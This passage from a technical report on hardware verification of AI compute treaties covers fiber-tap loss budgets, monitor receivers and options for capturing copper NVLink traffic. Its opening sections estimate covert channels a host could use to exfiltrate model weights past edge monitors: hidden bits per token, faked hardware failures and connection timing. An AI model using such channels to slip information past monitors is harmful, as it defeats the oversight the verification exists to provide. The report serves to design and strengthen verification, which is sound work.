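At that rate, a host could export a 1 TB model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues call this a worst case because it assumes every GPU is answering users at full speed and the host controls every answer. Still, 0.1 bits per token is about 0.3% to 0.6% of a cluster's output, several times the 0.1% in the earlier example. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that their checks would increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200, but for a service with much less output. The checks limit hidden information to a share of total output, so larger clusters can leak more.

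Cankaya's research note gives a much lower guess of about 100 bits per second for all tightly restricted edge traffic. The estimates probably differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how exactly the verifier can recompute answers. At 100 bits per second, exporting a 1 TB model would take about 2,500 years, but a hidden model could still send out three to six tokens per second. Cankaya considers this rate the most important unknown for deciding whether edge taps would be enough on their own.

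One way to reduce it is to combine weak evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested this approach on four models. It quickly detected less sophisticated exfiltration attempts, but missed some that hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

Exact recomputation would be more effective, because the verifier would no longer have to tolerate mismatches. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that software can reproduce a model's outputs bit for bit without identical hardware. The host must record certain details, such as how many requests the model processed together at each step, and its software must avoid certain operations whose order can vary. The reproduction software is a proof of concept not yet optimized for speed, but a verifier would need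 to recompute only a small sample.

Smaller channels would remain even then. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could convey about a kilobit per day by faking hardware failures, and a little more by timing when connections open and close. They doubt that any design could block every bit.

### Why taps inside the cluster would still help

Edge capture limits how much of a hidden job's results can leave the site, but it does not stop the job from running. Some jobs take enormous computation but have very short answers. For example, a host might run a large undeclared experiment to learn which of several training methods works best, and the answer would fit in a few bytes. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other checks on how the accelerators are used, including taps inside the cluster.

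Those taps are meant to capture evidence of the work itself, although storage taps would miss extra use of a declared model. A host would have to evade both the taps and the gateway for as long as the job ran.

A verifier could also move the gateways inward. Cankaya suggests that a cluster serving users could have a separate monitored boundary around each pod of a few hundred accelerators. The heavy traffic needed to run a model would stay inside the pod, and the pod's outside link would carry mostly prompts, answers, commands and files. At 0.77 Gb/s per unit, an ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could keep up with the prompts and answers. Training is harder to divide this way because pods working on the same model have to exchange gradients. The verifier would have to put the boundary around the whole training cluster or sample the traffic between pods.

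A whole training run might eventually fit in one rack, where optical taps on the compute fabric could not capture its traffic. Cankaya expects that NVL576, a rack system planned by NVIDIA, could use its internal copper links to train a model comparable to the frontier models of early 2026.

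## Whether 400 and 800 Gb/s links have light to spare for a tap

A passive tap has to leave enough light for the original receiver and send enough to the monitor. On single-mode links, a splitter that diverts 10% of the light usually fits within the limits in the Ethernet standards, though with little margin. Those limits leave almost no light to spare for a splitter on multimode links, but several companies sell taps for them, and laboratory tests suggest that some would work. Getting enough light to the monitor is often harder than leaving enough for the receiver, and faster lanes make it harder still.

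### How much loss a link allows

Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the power, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it. Because the scale is logarithmic, the losses along a cable add up. Engineers give absolute power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 mW and −10 dBm is 0.1 mW.

IEEE's Ethernet standards limit the total loss between two modules, including the fiber, the connectors and anything else in the path. Fluke Networks' *Fiber Certification Testing* (2025) gives the limit for a 400G DR4 link as 3.0 dB. That is the gap between the weakest laser the standard permits and the least light a receiver may need. For one of its DR4 modules, Cisco lists a minimum launch power of −2.9 dBm per lane and a minimum received power of −5.9 dBm:

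−2.9 dBm − 3.0 dB = −5.9 dBm

*Baseline Proposals for 800GE Over Eight Fiber Pairs for 500m and 2km* (Welch, 2022) proposes loss limits for 800 Gb/s links with eight lanes of 3 dB for the 500-meter version and 4 dB for the 2-kilometer version. The 500-meter version has a full power budget of 6.4 dB, but 3.4 dB of that is reserved for distortion and other penalties. The proposal allows no additional loss, so a tap's loss has to fit within the 3 dB.

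Multimode links have tighter loss limits. EdgeOptic's *QDD-400G-SR8-S Cisco Compatible 400G 100M SMF QSFP-DD module* has a link budget of 1.9 dB, and TSCOM's *Introduction of the Fiber Loss Budget Standard* gives the same figure for 400 Gb/s multimode links. Versions with 100 Gb/s lanes allow slightly less. Fluke Networks gives 1.8 dB for 400G SR4, and *Baseline Proposal for 800 GbE over Eight Pairs of MMF* (Murty, Parsons and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the same specifications for 800G SR8.

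| Link | Fiber | Lane speed | Reach | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400G SR8 | Multimode | 50 Gb/s | 100 m | 1.9 dB |
| 400G SR4, 800G SR8 | Multimode | 100 Gb/s | 100 m | 1.8 dB |
| 400G DR4, 800G DR8 | Single-mode | 100 Gb/s | 500 m | 3.0 dB |
| 800G DR8-2 | Single-mode | 100 Gb/s | 2 km | 4.0 dB |

### What a splitter takes

In an ideal splitter, the loss on the live branch depends only on the share of light that the branch keeps:

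loss = −10 × log₁₀(live share)

An ideal 90/10 splitter loses −10 × log₁₀(0.9) = 0.46 dB on its 90% branch. Cankaya allows another 0.2 dB for imperfections in the splitter, called excess loss, and 0.05 dB for each of two fusion splices, where a technician welds the splitter's fibers to the cable. Together, these add 0.3 dB to the loss on each branch.

| Split ratio | Live branch, ideal | Live branch, with excess and splices | Monitor branch, with excess and splices |
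|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.01 dB | 3.31 dB | 3.31 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.55 dB | 1.85 dB | 5.53 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | 0.76 dB | 10.30 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.22 dB | 0.52 dB | 13.31 dB |

Choosing 95/5 instead of 90/10 saves the live link only 0.24 dB but halves the light that reaches the monitor.

### DR4 and SR8 links with a tap

The connectors usually lose more light than the fiber. Cankaya assumes a loss of 0.35 dB at each mating, where two connectors join. A direct cable has two matings, while structured cabling, which passes through two patch panels, has four. Single-mode fiber loses 0.4 dB per kilometer and multimode fiber 3.0 dB per kilometer, so the fiber in the longest permitted cables loses 0.2 dB on a DR4 link and 0.3 dB on an SR8 link.

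With a 90/10 tap, the remaining margins on a DR4 link are:

- two matings: 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.70 − 0.76 = 1.34 dB
- four matings: 3.0 − 0.2 − 1.40 − 0.76 = 0.64 dB

On an SR8 link, they are:

- two matings: 1.9 − 0.3 − 0.70 − 0.76 = 0.14 dB
- four matings: 1.9 − 0.3 − 1.40 − 0.76 = −0.56 dB

The same calculation gives these margins for the other ratios:

| Tap | DR4, 2 matings | DR4, 4 matings | SR8, 2 matings | SR8, 4 matings |
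|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 dB | 1.40 dB | 0.90 dB | 0.20 dB |
| 95/5 | 1.58 dB | 0.88 dB | 0.38 dB | −0.32 dB |
| 90/10 | 1.34 dB | 0.64 dB | 0.14 dB | −0.56 dB |
| 70/30 | 0.25 dB | −0.45 dB | −0.95 dB | −1.65 dB |
| 50/50 | −1.21 dB | −1.91 dB | −2.41 dB | −3.11 dB |

Cankaya calls a tap feasible if at least 1.5 dB remains, marginal between 0.5 and 1.5 dB, and infeasible below 0.5 dB. By these thresholds, the only single-mode tap that is feasible at 500 meters is the 95/5 tap with two matings. The 95/5 tap with four matings and the 90/10 tap with either two or four are marginal, although Cankaya's summary describes all four combinations as feasible. A very short cable would bring the 90/10 tap with two matings just over 1.5 dB, but a link with four matings would have at most 1.08 dB left at any length.

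The summary also calls a 95/5 tap feasible on a multimode link with direct cabling. But by Cankaya's thresholds, the tap is infeasible at 100 meters, and even a very short cable would leave at most 0.68 dB to spare, which is marginal.

But the 1.5 dB threshold is strict. A 500-meter DR4 link with four matings falls below it even without a tap, and Cankaya takes the four-mating layout from an NVIDIA reference design. A marginal link still meets the standard but has little room for dirt, aging or poor connectors.

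Connector quality can easily change the result. Mullins, in *Kabelprüfung101*, explains that an American cabling standard permits up to 0.75 dB per connector. Four connectors at that limit would use up all 3.0 dB. The DR4 limit also falls to 2.7 dB if all four connectors reflect more light than they should, according to Fluke Networks. A 90/10 tap would then leave 0.34 dB.

An operator could gain margin for a tap by using 2-kilometer modules on shorter links. Their 4 dB loss limit adds 1 dB to every DR4 margin in the table, so a 90/10 tap with four matings would leave 1.64 dB. Welch wrote in 2022 that large data center operators already used the 400 Gb/s version extensively, and Cisco sells an 800 Gb/s version.

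Multimode links may also become less common within scalable units. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes single-mode 400G DR4 modules for the links between servers and switches.

### Why companies sell taps for multimode links

Profitap's *MTP Fiber TAP* is a 50/50 splitter sold for 400G SR8 links. It can lose up to 4.2 dB, not counting external connectors, which is more than twice the loss allowed for the whole link. Eaton's *Fiber TAP Cassette*, a 70/30 multimode tap, can lose up to 3.0 dB on one branch and 7.0 dB on the other. Eaton lists 400 Gb/s among the supported speeds, although the product highlights mention only 40 and 100 Gb/s. Cubro's *400Gbit SR8 TAP* (2024) is another 50/50 tap for SR8, but its data sheet gives no loss figure.

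These products can work because the standards assume the worst permitted module at each end. With two matings and 30 meters of fiber, a link through Profitap's tap could lose about 5.0 dB, or 3.1 dB more than the limit. It would still run if its laser and receiver were together at least 3.1 dB better than required. This is plausible because modules vary widely. Cisco's 800 Gb/s multimode module, for example, can launch from −4.6 to 4 dBm per lane. A short cable also distorts the signal less than the 100 meters the standard allows for.

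Corning's *Network Performance* describes tests of how much loss real modules can tolerate. Engineers sent signals from several types of 400 Gb/s modules, including DR4, through a 50/50 tap and half the rated length of fiber, then added loss until the link failed. In the 13 published results, the tap and fiber together lost 4.0 to 7.0 dB, and the links still had 4.3 to 9.1 dB to spare. In one DR4 test, the receiver made no bit errors at −11.0 dBm, 5.1 dB below the −5.9 dBm minimum.

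Corning also tested three 100 Gb/s multimode modules through a 50/50 tap and 50 meters of fiber. The links lost about 4 dB and could tolerate at least another 4.7 dB. Each lane carried 50 Gb/s. *400 Gb/s 100-m 8-pair MMF objective baseline proposal* (King and Kolesar, 2018) proposes the same lane speed for SR8. The result therefore makes the SR8 taps on the market more credible, but it is weaker evidence for tapping multimode links with 100 Gb/s lanes.

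Corning sells the taps it tested, and it warns that extra connectors and differences between vendors would reduce the margins. A treaty also needs taps on nearly every link of a given kind, including those with weaker modules. An operator relying on modules that exceed the standard would have to test each link, then test it again after replacing a module, because the replacement could meet the standard and still be too weak for the tap.

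### Weak links in a large cluster

Even if a typical link can spare the light, a large cluster will have some that can't. John, He and colleagues (2025), in *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters*, describe how Meta monitors its optical modules throughout their working lives. Cankaya reports their data on the lowest power one type of module received during a day. The first percentile was −3.42 dBm, and the tail extended below −8 dBm.

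A 90/10 tap would lower all of these readings by about 0.76 dB. Cankaya concludes that even a 0.5 dB loss would measurably increase failures across the fleet, especially as lasers weaken with age. He therefore prefers 95/5 taps where possible.

Most of the links in Meta's data, however, appear to have enough light. If the modules had the same −5.9 dBm minimum as DR4, about 99% of them would have received at least 2.5 dB more than they needed. This comparison is rough because Cankaya does not name the type of module. At a site with 200,000 GPUs and about 200,000 links leaving its scalable units, the weakest 1% would be about 2,000 links. The operator could measure received power before installing the taps, then clean the connectors or replace the modules on those links. But Cisco's data sheet cautions that adequate power alone does not prove that a link is healthy.

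A small loss can matter because many failures are brief, such as link flaps, in which a link drops and then recovers. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) attributes flaps to changes in optical power, such as those caused by dust passing through a module's light path. A tap leaves a link less margin to absorb these changes.

*Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites reports of 5,000 to 60,000 link flaps a day in production AI clusters. Aging optics and poor connectors also corrupt packets. If each link loses 5 in 100,000 packets, the rate *Ordered Chaos* uses, about 3 in 10,000 would fail to cross a path of six links. Degraded links can temporarily lose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 packets.

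How much this disrupts training depends on the network and on which link fails. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes clusters that spread traffic over several parallel networks and that OpenAI has used to train its recent models. Links between switches flap constantly, but few network failures stop a job or slow it much. Engineers give repairing these flaps a very low priority. When a module on a leaf switch repeatedly dropped all four of its links, throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered.

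A flap in a network card's own module is more serious, because the card loses all its ports and its connections fail. In a cluster like this, taps between leaf and spine switches would put training at less risk than taps between servers and leaf switches. Other clusters may tolerate flaps less well. According to Cankaya, Meta proposes judging optical links by how often they are interrupted each year, since even a brief interruption can disrupt a training job.

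### Whether the monitor can read its share

The monitor needs a sensitive receiver because it gets little light. Cankaya assumes that a DR4 laser launches between 0 and 3 dBm per lane. After a 90/10 tap with excess and splice losses, the monitor would receive −10.3 to −7.3 dBm. A 95/5 tap would deliver −13.3 to −10.3 dBm. Connectors between the laser and the splitter would reduce these levels further, so placing the splitter near the transmitting end helps the monitor. The live receiver gets the same light wherever the splitter is.

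Whether this is enough depends on the speed of each lane, not the total speed of the link. DR4 and DR8 lanes both run at 100 Gb/s, or 53.125 gigabaud (billion symbols per second). An eight-lane 800 Gb/s link therefore needs twice as many receivers as a 400G DR4 link but is otherwise no harder to read. A 200 Gb/s lane is harder because it runs at roughly 112 gigabaud. Cankaya's note labels the two lane speeds "400G per lane" and "800G per lane", which makes current 800 Gb/s links look harder to read than they are.

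The simplest suitable detector is a PIN photodiode, which turns light into current without amplifying it. Cankaya cites one that Chen and colleagues demonstrated in 2024, which could read a 56-gigabaud signal at −9.7 dBm with equalizer circuits correcting distortion. Without equalization, it would need closer to −6 dBm. For 112 gigabaud, the best published PIN result that Cankaya found was −4.8 dBm. An avalanche photodiode (APD) multiplies the current internally, and a data sheet for a commercial 400 Gb/s long-distance module with APDs lists a sensitivity of −12.1 dBm.

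| Receiver | Sensitivity | Margin with a 90/10 tap | Margin with a 95/5 tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN at 56 gigabaud | −9.7 dBm | −0.6 to +2.4 dB | −3.6 to −0.6 dB |
| APD at 53 gigabaud | −12.1 dBm | +1.8 to +4.8 dB | −1.2 to +1.8 dB |
| PIN at 112 gigabaud | −4.8 dBm | −5.5 to −2.5 dB | −8.5 to −5.5 dB |

Cankaya gives a power margin of −0.3 to +2.7 dB for the 90/10 tap with a PIN receiver, but this omits the 0.3 dB of excess and splice loss. Cankaya also suggests that a PIN receiver might read the output of a 95/5 tap, but that output would be too weak even with the strongest laser in the assumed range.

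The launch powers are typical values, and a weaker laser could still meet the standard. Welch's proposal permits a lane with low distortion to launch as little as −0.8 dBm, measured as the difference between its brightest and dimmest levels. A 90/10 tap would then deliver −11.1 dBm to the monitor, 1.4 dB too little for the PIN receiver. However, the DR4 receiver in Corning's test worked at −11.0 dBm, which suggests that some ordinary modules could read a 90/10 monitor branch without special equipment.

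None of these margins includes the loss in the optical switch that would choose which link to record. That loss could easily use up the margin that remains with a PIN receiver. A verifier should probably plan on APDs for 100 Gb/s lanes, even with 90/10 taps.

At 200 Gb/s per lane, a 90/10 tap would leave the PIN receiver 2.5 to 5.5 dB short of the light it needs. Cankaya estimates that APDs are 5 to 8 dB more sensitive than PIN photodiodes. The same advantage at 112 gigabaud would close most or all of that gap, but the commercial APD that Cankaya names is for 56 gigabaud. Cankaya therefore thinks optical amplification will probably be necessary at the higher speed. Options include semiconductor and bismuth-doped fiber amplifiers, which would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link recorded at one time. Amplifiers also add noise, and nobody has established whether the signal would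 remain clean enough.

This cost affects the choice between 90/10 and 95/5 taps. A 95/5 tap saves the live link 0.24 dB but halves the monitor's light, which would be a poor trade if every link needed its own amplifier. The trade makes more sense if many links share one recorder, because the verifier could then spend more on a sensitive receiver.

Faster lanes need not reduce the loss a tap can add on the live branch. For 200 Gb/s lanes, Welch (2022) proposed keeping the link loss limits at 3 dB for 500 meters and 4 dB for 2 kilometers. The limits for the next generation, with 400 Gb/s lanes, are less certain. In *Building Toward a Baseline* (June 2026), Welch asked whether the existing model of link loss is the best representation of AI networks. A lower limit would leave less room for taps, so governments that expect to install them have a reason to take part in the discussion.

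The same trade-off is tighter on multimode links. A 95/5 tap is the least likely to disrupt the live link, but even a lane launching at 4 dBm, the maximum for Cisco's 800 Gb/s multimode module, would deliver only −9.3 dBm to the monitor, 3 dB below the −6.3 dBm the module needs. Cankaya expects a dedicated PIN receiver to improve on ordinary modules by only 1 to 2 dB and knows of no suitable amplifier at the 850-nanometer wavelength these links use. A 50/50 tap sends the monitor much more light but exceeds the live link's loss limit. For a treaty, replacing multimode links with single-mode ones looks more dependable than relying on modules that happen to exceed the standard.

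### Google's bidirectional links

Google's recent clusters of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its own AI accelerators, are also difficult to tap, even though their links use single-mode fiber. Each fiber carries light both ways at once, at the same wavelength. Devices called circulators separate the incoming and outgoing light, and Cankaya notes that a good deal of light is lost in them. The links also pass through optical switches, which use up much of the remaining loss budget.

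Sending light both ways does not by itself rule out a tap. The multimode modules that Corning tested were also bidirectional, but they used a different wavelength for each direction. In Google's design, the main obstacle to tapping is the loss already in the path.

Taps between pods could miss all the traffic from training a frontier model. A TPU pod can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, which, according to Cankaya, is enough to train such a model without sending traffic to another pod.

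Google could replace the modules with ones that use a separate fiber for each direction, but each link would then need twice as many optical switch ports. Needing fewer ports is a major advantage of the current design. Faster modules might avoid the extra ports by carrying the same traffic over half as many links.

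## Copper links, co-packaged optics and linear-drive optics

Copper is the main threat to fiber-tap coverage because NVIDIA's newest racks keep more of a training job's traffic on short copper wires. Two newer kinds of optical equipment, co-packaged and linear-drive optics, change the hardware at the ends of a fiber but leave the fiber in place. To capture traffic on copper, a verifier would need chipmakers to help build monitoring into the chips.

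### Why a splitter does not work on copper

A second wire joined to a high-speed pair reflects part of the signal and distorts the rest. There is also little signal to share. According to Cankaya, a signal at the speed of current NVLink wires, about 200 Gb/s per lane, can lose up to 45 dB on the way. That leaves about 1/32,000 of its power, whereas a DR4 fiber link at its loss limit still delivers half. The receiving chip has to reconstruct the data with heavy digital processing. A copper tap would have to do the same and then transmit a fresh copy, so it could not be passive.

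Each copper channel in NVIDIA's Rubin generation carries data in both directions at once, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). A device in the middle of the wire would have to separate the two signals before it could copy either one.

### How much traffic stays in the rack

Each of the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack has 36 NVLink ports at 200 Gb/s, and each port needs one pair of wires in each direction. *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric*, a Dell presentation by Alavirad (2026), calculates that the rack therefore contains 5,184 pairs. All of them must be short, because passive copper at this speed reaches only about one meter according to Alavirad, or two meters according to Patel and colleagues.

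The next version, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, is already in use. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that it had shipped, and Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The rack still connects 72 GPUs, but each can send 14.4 Tb/s over NVLink, twice as much as before.

Its planned successor, a rack called Kyber, would hold 144 GPU packages of four chips each, so some writers call it NVL144 and others NVL576. NVIDIA planned it for 2027, but *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis report that blamed a delay on problems with a circuit board inside the rack. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay. In its November results, the company said its roadmap was on track.

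| Rack | GPU packages | GPU memory | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 13.5 TB | In use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | About 21 TB | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 144 | About 150 TB | Due in 2027, or reportedly 2028 |

The memory figures Cankaya collected suggest how large a model each rack could train without using the compute fabric. Lucid's estimates imply about 8 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's assumption for today's frontier, would need 48 TB. That would require the GPU memory of four GB200 racks or three Vera Rubin racks, but would fit easily in one Kyber rack.

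A rack can have enough memory to hold a model and still take a long time to train it. A violation on the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues would take dozens of Kyber racks. If the racks trained one model together, they would still have to exchange gradients over fiber. The more serious problem is that each rack could train its own full copy using a method like DiLoCo, which would leave much less traffic between racks for taps to sample.

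### Huawei's optical alternative

Scale-up networks can use optical links instead of copper. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does, which let Huawei spread the accelerators over many racks instead of packing them into one. A verifier could in principle put splitters on those links if the links have enough optical power to spare.

Other companies may not copy this design soon. Patel and colleagues consider plug-in optical modules too expensive and power-hungry to match NVLink's bandwidth. Under a US-China agreement, fiber taps might therefore reach more of the traffic in a Huawei cluster than in an NVIDIA one, and China could reasonably object.

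### What co-packaged optics changes

In an ordinary switch, data travels 15 to 30 centimeters over copper from the switch chip to a module in the front panel. A signal processor in the module cleans up the signal, and an optical engine converts it to light. Co-packaged optics puts the optical engine in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the copper path to a few centimeters and removes the need for a separate signal processor. Patel and colleagues estimate that this cuts the power needed for 800 Gb/s from 16–17 watts to 4–5 watts. Most designs keep the lasers in replaceable units outside the package, because lasers fail more often than the other parts.

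The fiber still leaves through the front panel. NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 Q3450, a co-packaged InfiniBand switch, has 144 fiber connectors, each for an 800 Gb/s port. With four 200 Gb/s lanes in each direction, a port needs eight fibers:

144 ports × 8 fibers = 1,152 fibers

A technician could install splitters on these cables just as on cables from plug-in modules. The splitters would be especially useful here because NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches do not support port mirroring.

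With co-packaged optics, the verifier loses access to the module. For links that are hard to tap optically, Cankaya suggests a device that would sit between a module and its socket and copy the electrical signal, but a co-packaged switch has no such socket. The operator also cannot swap in a better module, which is the easiest remedy for a link too weak to tolerate a tap. Engineers can detach the optical engines on the Q3450, but only by opening the switch and working around the other fibers. NVIDIA solders the engines in place on its co-packaged Spectrum-X switches.

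Co-packaged optics may fail less often than plug-in modules. Meta tested 15 of Broadcom's co-packaged Bailly switches and found an average of 2.6 million device-hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for plug-in modules. Patel and colleagues caution that 15 switches in a laboratory are weak evidence about thousands in production. A single failure that technicians cannot repair could also affect 64 ports at 800 Gb/s.

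Co-packaging doesn't necessarily reduce the light available for a tap. Nowell and Roberts explain that a co-packaged port can connect to a plug-in module if both use the same type of optical interface. The usual loss limit then applies, and a 90/10 tap uses the same share of it as on a link between two plug-in modules. But Patel and colleagues warn that vendors can't yet guarantee such compatibility. If one vendor supplied both ends of a proprietary link, it could set a lower limit, and a verifier would need to know that limit before choosing a splitter.

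Lane speed is a bigger obstacle for the monitor than co-packaging. The Q3450's 200 Gb/s lanes are as hard to read through a 90/10 tap as those of a plug-in module. Bailly uses 100 Gb/s lanes, so its links should be easier to read.

Co-packaged switches could also reduce coverage by having more ports. NVIDIA's Spectrum 6800 has 512 ports at 800 Gb/s. If half the ports on each leaf switch connect to servers, a network with two tiers can support:

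2 × (512 / 2)² = 131,072 GPUs

Each leaf switch would serve 256 network cards, compared with 32 for a 64-port switch. Taps between leaf and spine switches would miss all traffic among those 256 cards, so the verifier would have to tap the cables between servers and leaf switches instead.

### Shipments in 2026

Co-packaged switches are on the market but still uncommon. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* cites the analysis firm TrendForce, which found that NVIDIA had begun shipping its Spectrum-X version to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping its Bailly switch in limited numbers. The cloud company Lambda had installed one of NVIDIA's co-packaged InfiniBand switches by June, according to TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026).

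In January, Patel and colleagues forecast shipments of 10,000 to 15,000 co-packaged switches during the year. If each had 144 ports, that would be 1.4 to 2.2 million ports. Cankaya cites a forecast of 71 million plug-in modules at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s. A verifier installing taps in the next year or two would therefore mostly encounter plug-in modules.

### If scale-up networks move to fiber

Patel and colleagues expect co-packaged optics to matter most in scale-up networks, where NVIDIA is likely to adopt it in Feynman, the generation after Rubin. This would move traffic from copper to fiber and let taps capture exchanges they now miss.

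A verifier would have to tap a very large number of fibers. Alavirad describes a hypothetical cluster of 512 GPUs, each with 128 optical ports at 200 Gb/s. With one fiber in each direction for each port, the cluster would need 131,072 fibers. A verifier could tap only the 65,536 that lead from the GPUs to the switches, because all traffic between GPUs would cross one of them. At $24 per fiber, the splitters would cost about $1.6 million. Cankaya's design connects 256 fibers to each optical switch, so the cluster would need 256 of these switches, which would cost $2.6 to $3.8 million in total.

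Two of Cankaya's example units, with 512 GPUs in total, cost about $24 million. The taps would raise that by 17% to 23%, far above Cankaya's 5% ceiling. The percentage would be lower with newer GPUs, which cost more, or with bulk discounts on the taps.

### Linear-drive modules

Linear-drive modules also plug into the front panel and use ordinary fiber, so a splitter can go in the same places. They save power by omitting the signal processor. As Alavirad explains, an ordinary link processes the signal digitally at four points, in the chip and module at each end. A link with linear modules at both ends does so only in the two chips, and distortion from circuit boards, connectors, modules and fiber accumulates between them.

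Linear modules make the effect of a tap harder to predict. A 90/10 tap takes the same share of light as it would on a conventional link, but a linear receiving module cannot clean up the weaker signal before passing it on. Nowell and Roberts note that performance varies between ports because each has a different copper path behind it. Two links with the same optical power could therefore have different margins. Linear modules also provide fewer of the signal-quality measurements an operator would need to identify links too weak for a tap. Error counts from the switch chip would still help, since the chip handles error correction. An operator should probably test every linear link with a splitter in place instead of relying on its calculated loss.

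The monitor can avoid some of these difficulties because its receiver can have a signal processor of its own.

Alavirad expects linear modules to appear first in network cards. A card has one short copper path to its module, while a switch has 64 paths that all differ, and servers have less power and cooling to spare than switches. Taps between leaf and spine switches would not affect these early linear links.

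Adoption of linear pluggable optics (LPOs) was slow in 2026, and Alavirad's July presentation still had "Where are the LPOs?" on its agenda. Cisco planned a third-quarter introduction of an 800 Gb/s linear module that would use half as much power as an ordinary one. According to Nowell and Roberts, linear modules work well with 100 Gb/s lanes, but early modules with 200 Gb/s lanes are more likely to keep part of the signal processing.

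### Capture inside the switch chip

Data on a copper link is already in digital form inside the chips at each end, which is the best argument for involving chip vendors. Cankaya's tapswitch would copy a sample of that data inside the chip and send it to a monitoring port. In an NVL72 rack, all traffic between GPUs passes through 18 switch chips. The verifier could monitor those chips instead of 5,184 pairs of wires and get more complete coverage than any fiber tap can provide.

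The samples would not need much bandwidth. In a GB300 rack, the GPUs can together send:

72 × 900 GB/s = 64.8 TB/s ≈ 518 Tb/s

Cankaya suggests sampling 0.01% of traffic on the compute fabric. Sampling this traffic at the same rate would produce about 52 Gb/s per rack, or 3 Gb/s per switch chip, which each chip could send through an ordinary 10 Gb/s port. If that port used fiber, the host could check its output with a splitter.

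### Capture in a retimer

To clean up a signal, a retimer first recovers the data, so it has a digital copy. Standard retimers have no output for this copy, but a manufacturer could add one. A verifier could then work with a retimer company without asking NVIDIA to redesign its switch chip, though someone would still have to fit the retimers into a very crowded rack.

Current retimers of this kind add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, and Cankaya expects a longer delay at NVLink's speed. By comparison, an entire Tomahawk Ultra switch adds less than 250 nanoseconds. Data going from one GPU to another crosses two wires, but a retimer on the first would be enough to capture it. Capturing traffic this way would still mean monitoring 2,592 pairs per rack. The retimers would add delay to the scale-up network, where tensor parallelism requires several exchanges per layer.

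Simpler chips that extend the reach of copper would not work as taps. The linear regenerators Alavirad describes use only about half a watt per 200 Gb/s lane, but they strengthen the signal without decoding it, so they have no digital data to copy.

Encryption could limit both approaches. NVIDIA plans to extend hardware-protected encryption across its processors and NVLink. If the keys never left the protected hardware, neither the host nor the verifier could read the copied data.

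### The FlexHEG network card

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose putting a monitoring processor beside each accelerator. The main parts of their system, FlexHEG, are a "guarantee processor", which checks that the accelerator is following agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which reveals tampering. In the version they recommend for stronger guarantees, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator, so it does not have to rely on the accelerator's reports.

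One way to capture this traffic is to modify or replace the network card, which already handles the accelerator's traffic to other servers. A company other than the accelerator's manufacturer might be able to make the new card. Unlike a splitter, it could also block prohibited activity. Its design would be open to inspection, and it could check workloads automatically without showing model details to an inspector.

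The main gap is NVLink, which bypasses the network card. Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly. A monitoring card might use this feature to sample data that never leaves the rack. But the request would pass through several other components, and a sophisticated host might be able to falsify the response. NVIDIA's current confidential-computing mode also blocks this access.

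### Lead time and trust in the vendor

| Approach | Traffic it could capture | Who must help | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring output in the switch chip | All traffic through that chip | Switch vendor | At least a year before manufacturing |
| Retimer with a monitoring output | Traffic on each fitted wire | Retimer vendor and rack builder | At least a year before manufacturing |
| FlexHEG network card | Traffic leaving through the card, perhaps samples of GPU memory | Possibly a third party | Less than for a built-in processor |
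| FlexHEG processor built into the accelerator | Potentially all data entering or leaving the accelerator | Accelerator manufacturer | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older accelerators |

The last estimate is one to four years to change the leading accelerator designs, followed by 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, this process would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. A modified switch chip might spread faster if vendors could replace the switches in existing racks and keep the GPUs.

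Petrie and Aarne expect retrofitted monitors to be available sooner than built-in ones but easier for an attacker to disconnect. Building the monitor into the accelerator would make it harder to disconnect and would stop a host from diverting chips before a monitor is added. But outsiders would find a built-in monitor harder to inspect, so Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping it in a separate part of the chip with a published design.

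Even publishing a chip's design does not prove that the manufactured chip matches it. The host can check what leaves the monitoring port, but the verifier also needs to know that the chip has omitted nothing. The verifier could run a known program on randomly chosen racks and check that samples appeared at the expected rate. This would expose a faulty chip, but perhaps not one with a hidden command to ignore certain traffic. China would have to rely on an American company's chips to monitor NVIDIA clusters, and the United States would have to rely on Huawei's chips to monitor Huawei clusters.

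Vendors could shorten the delay by adding a monitoring output to their next switch chips before any agreement exists. The output could stay disconnected until both sides had inspected it.

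## Which links must be tapped to see all traffic between servers

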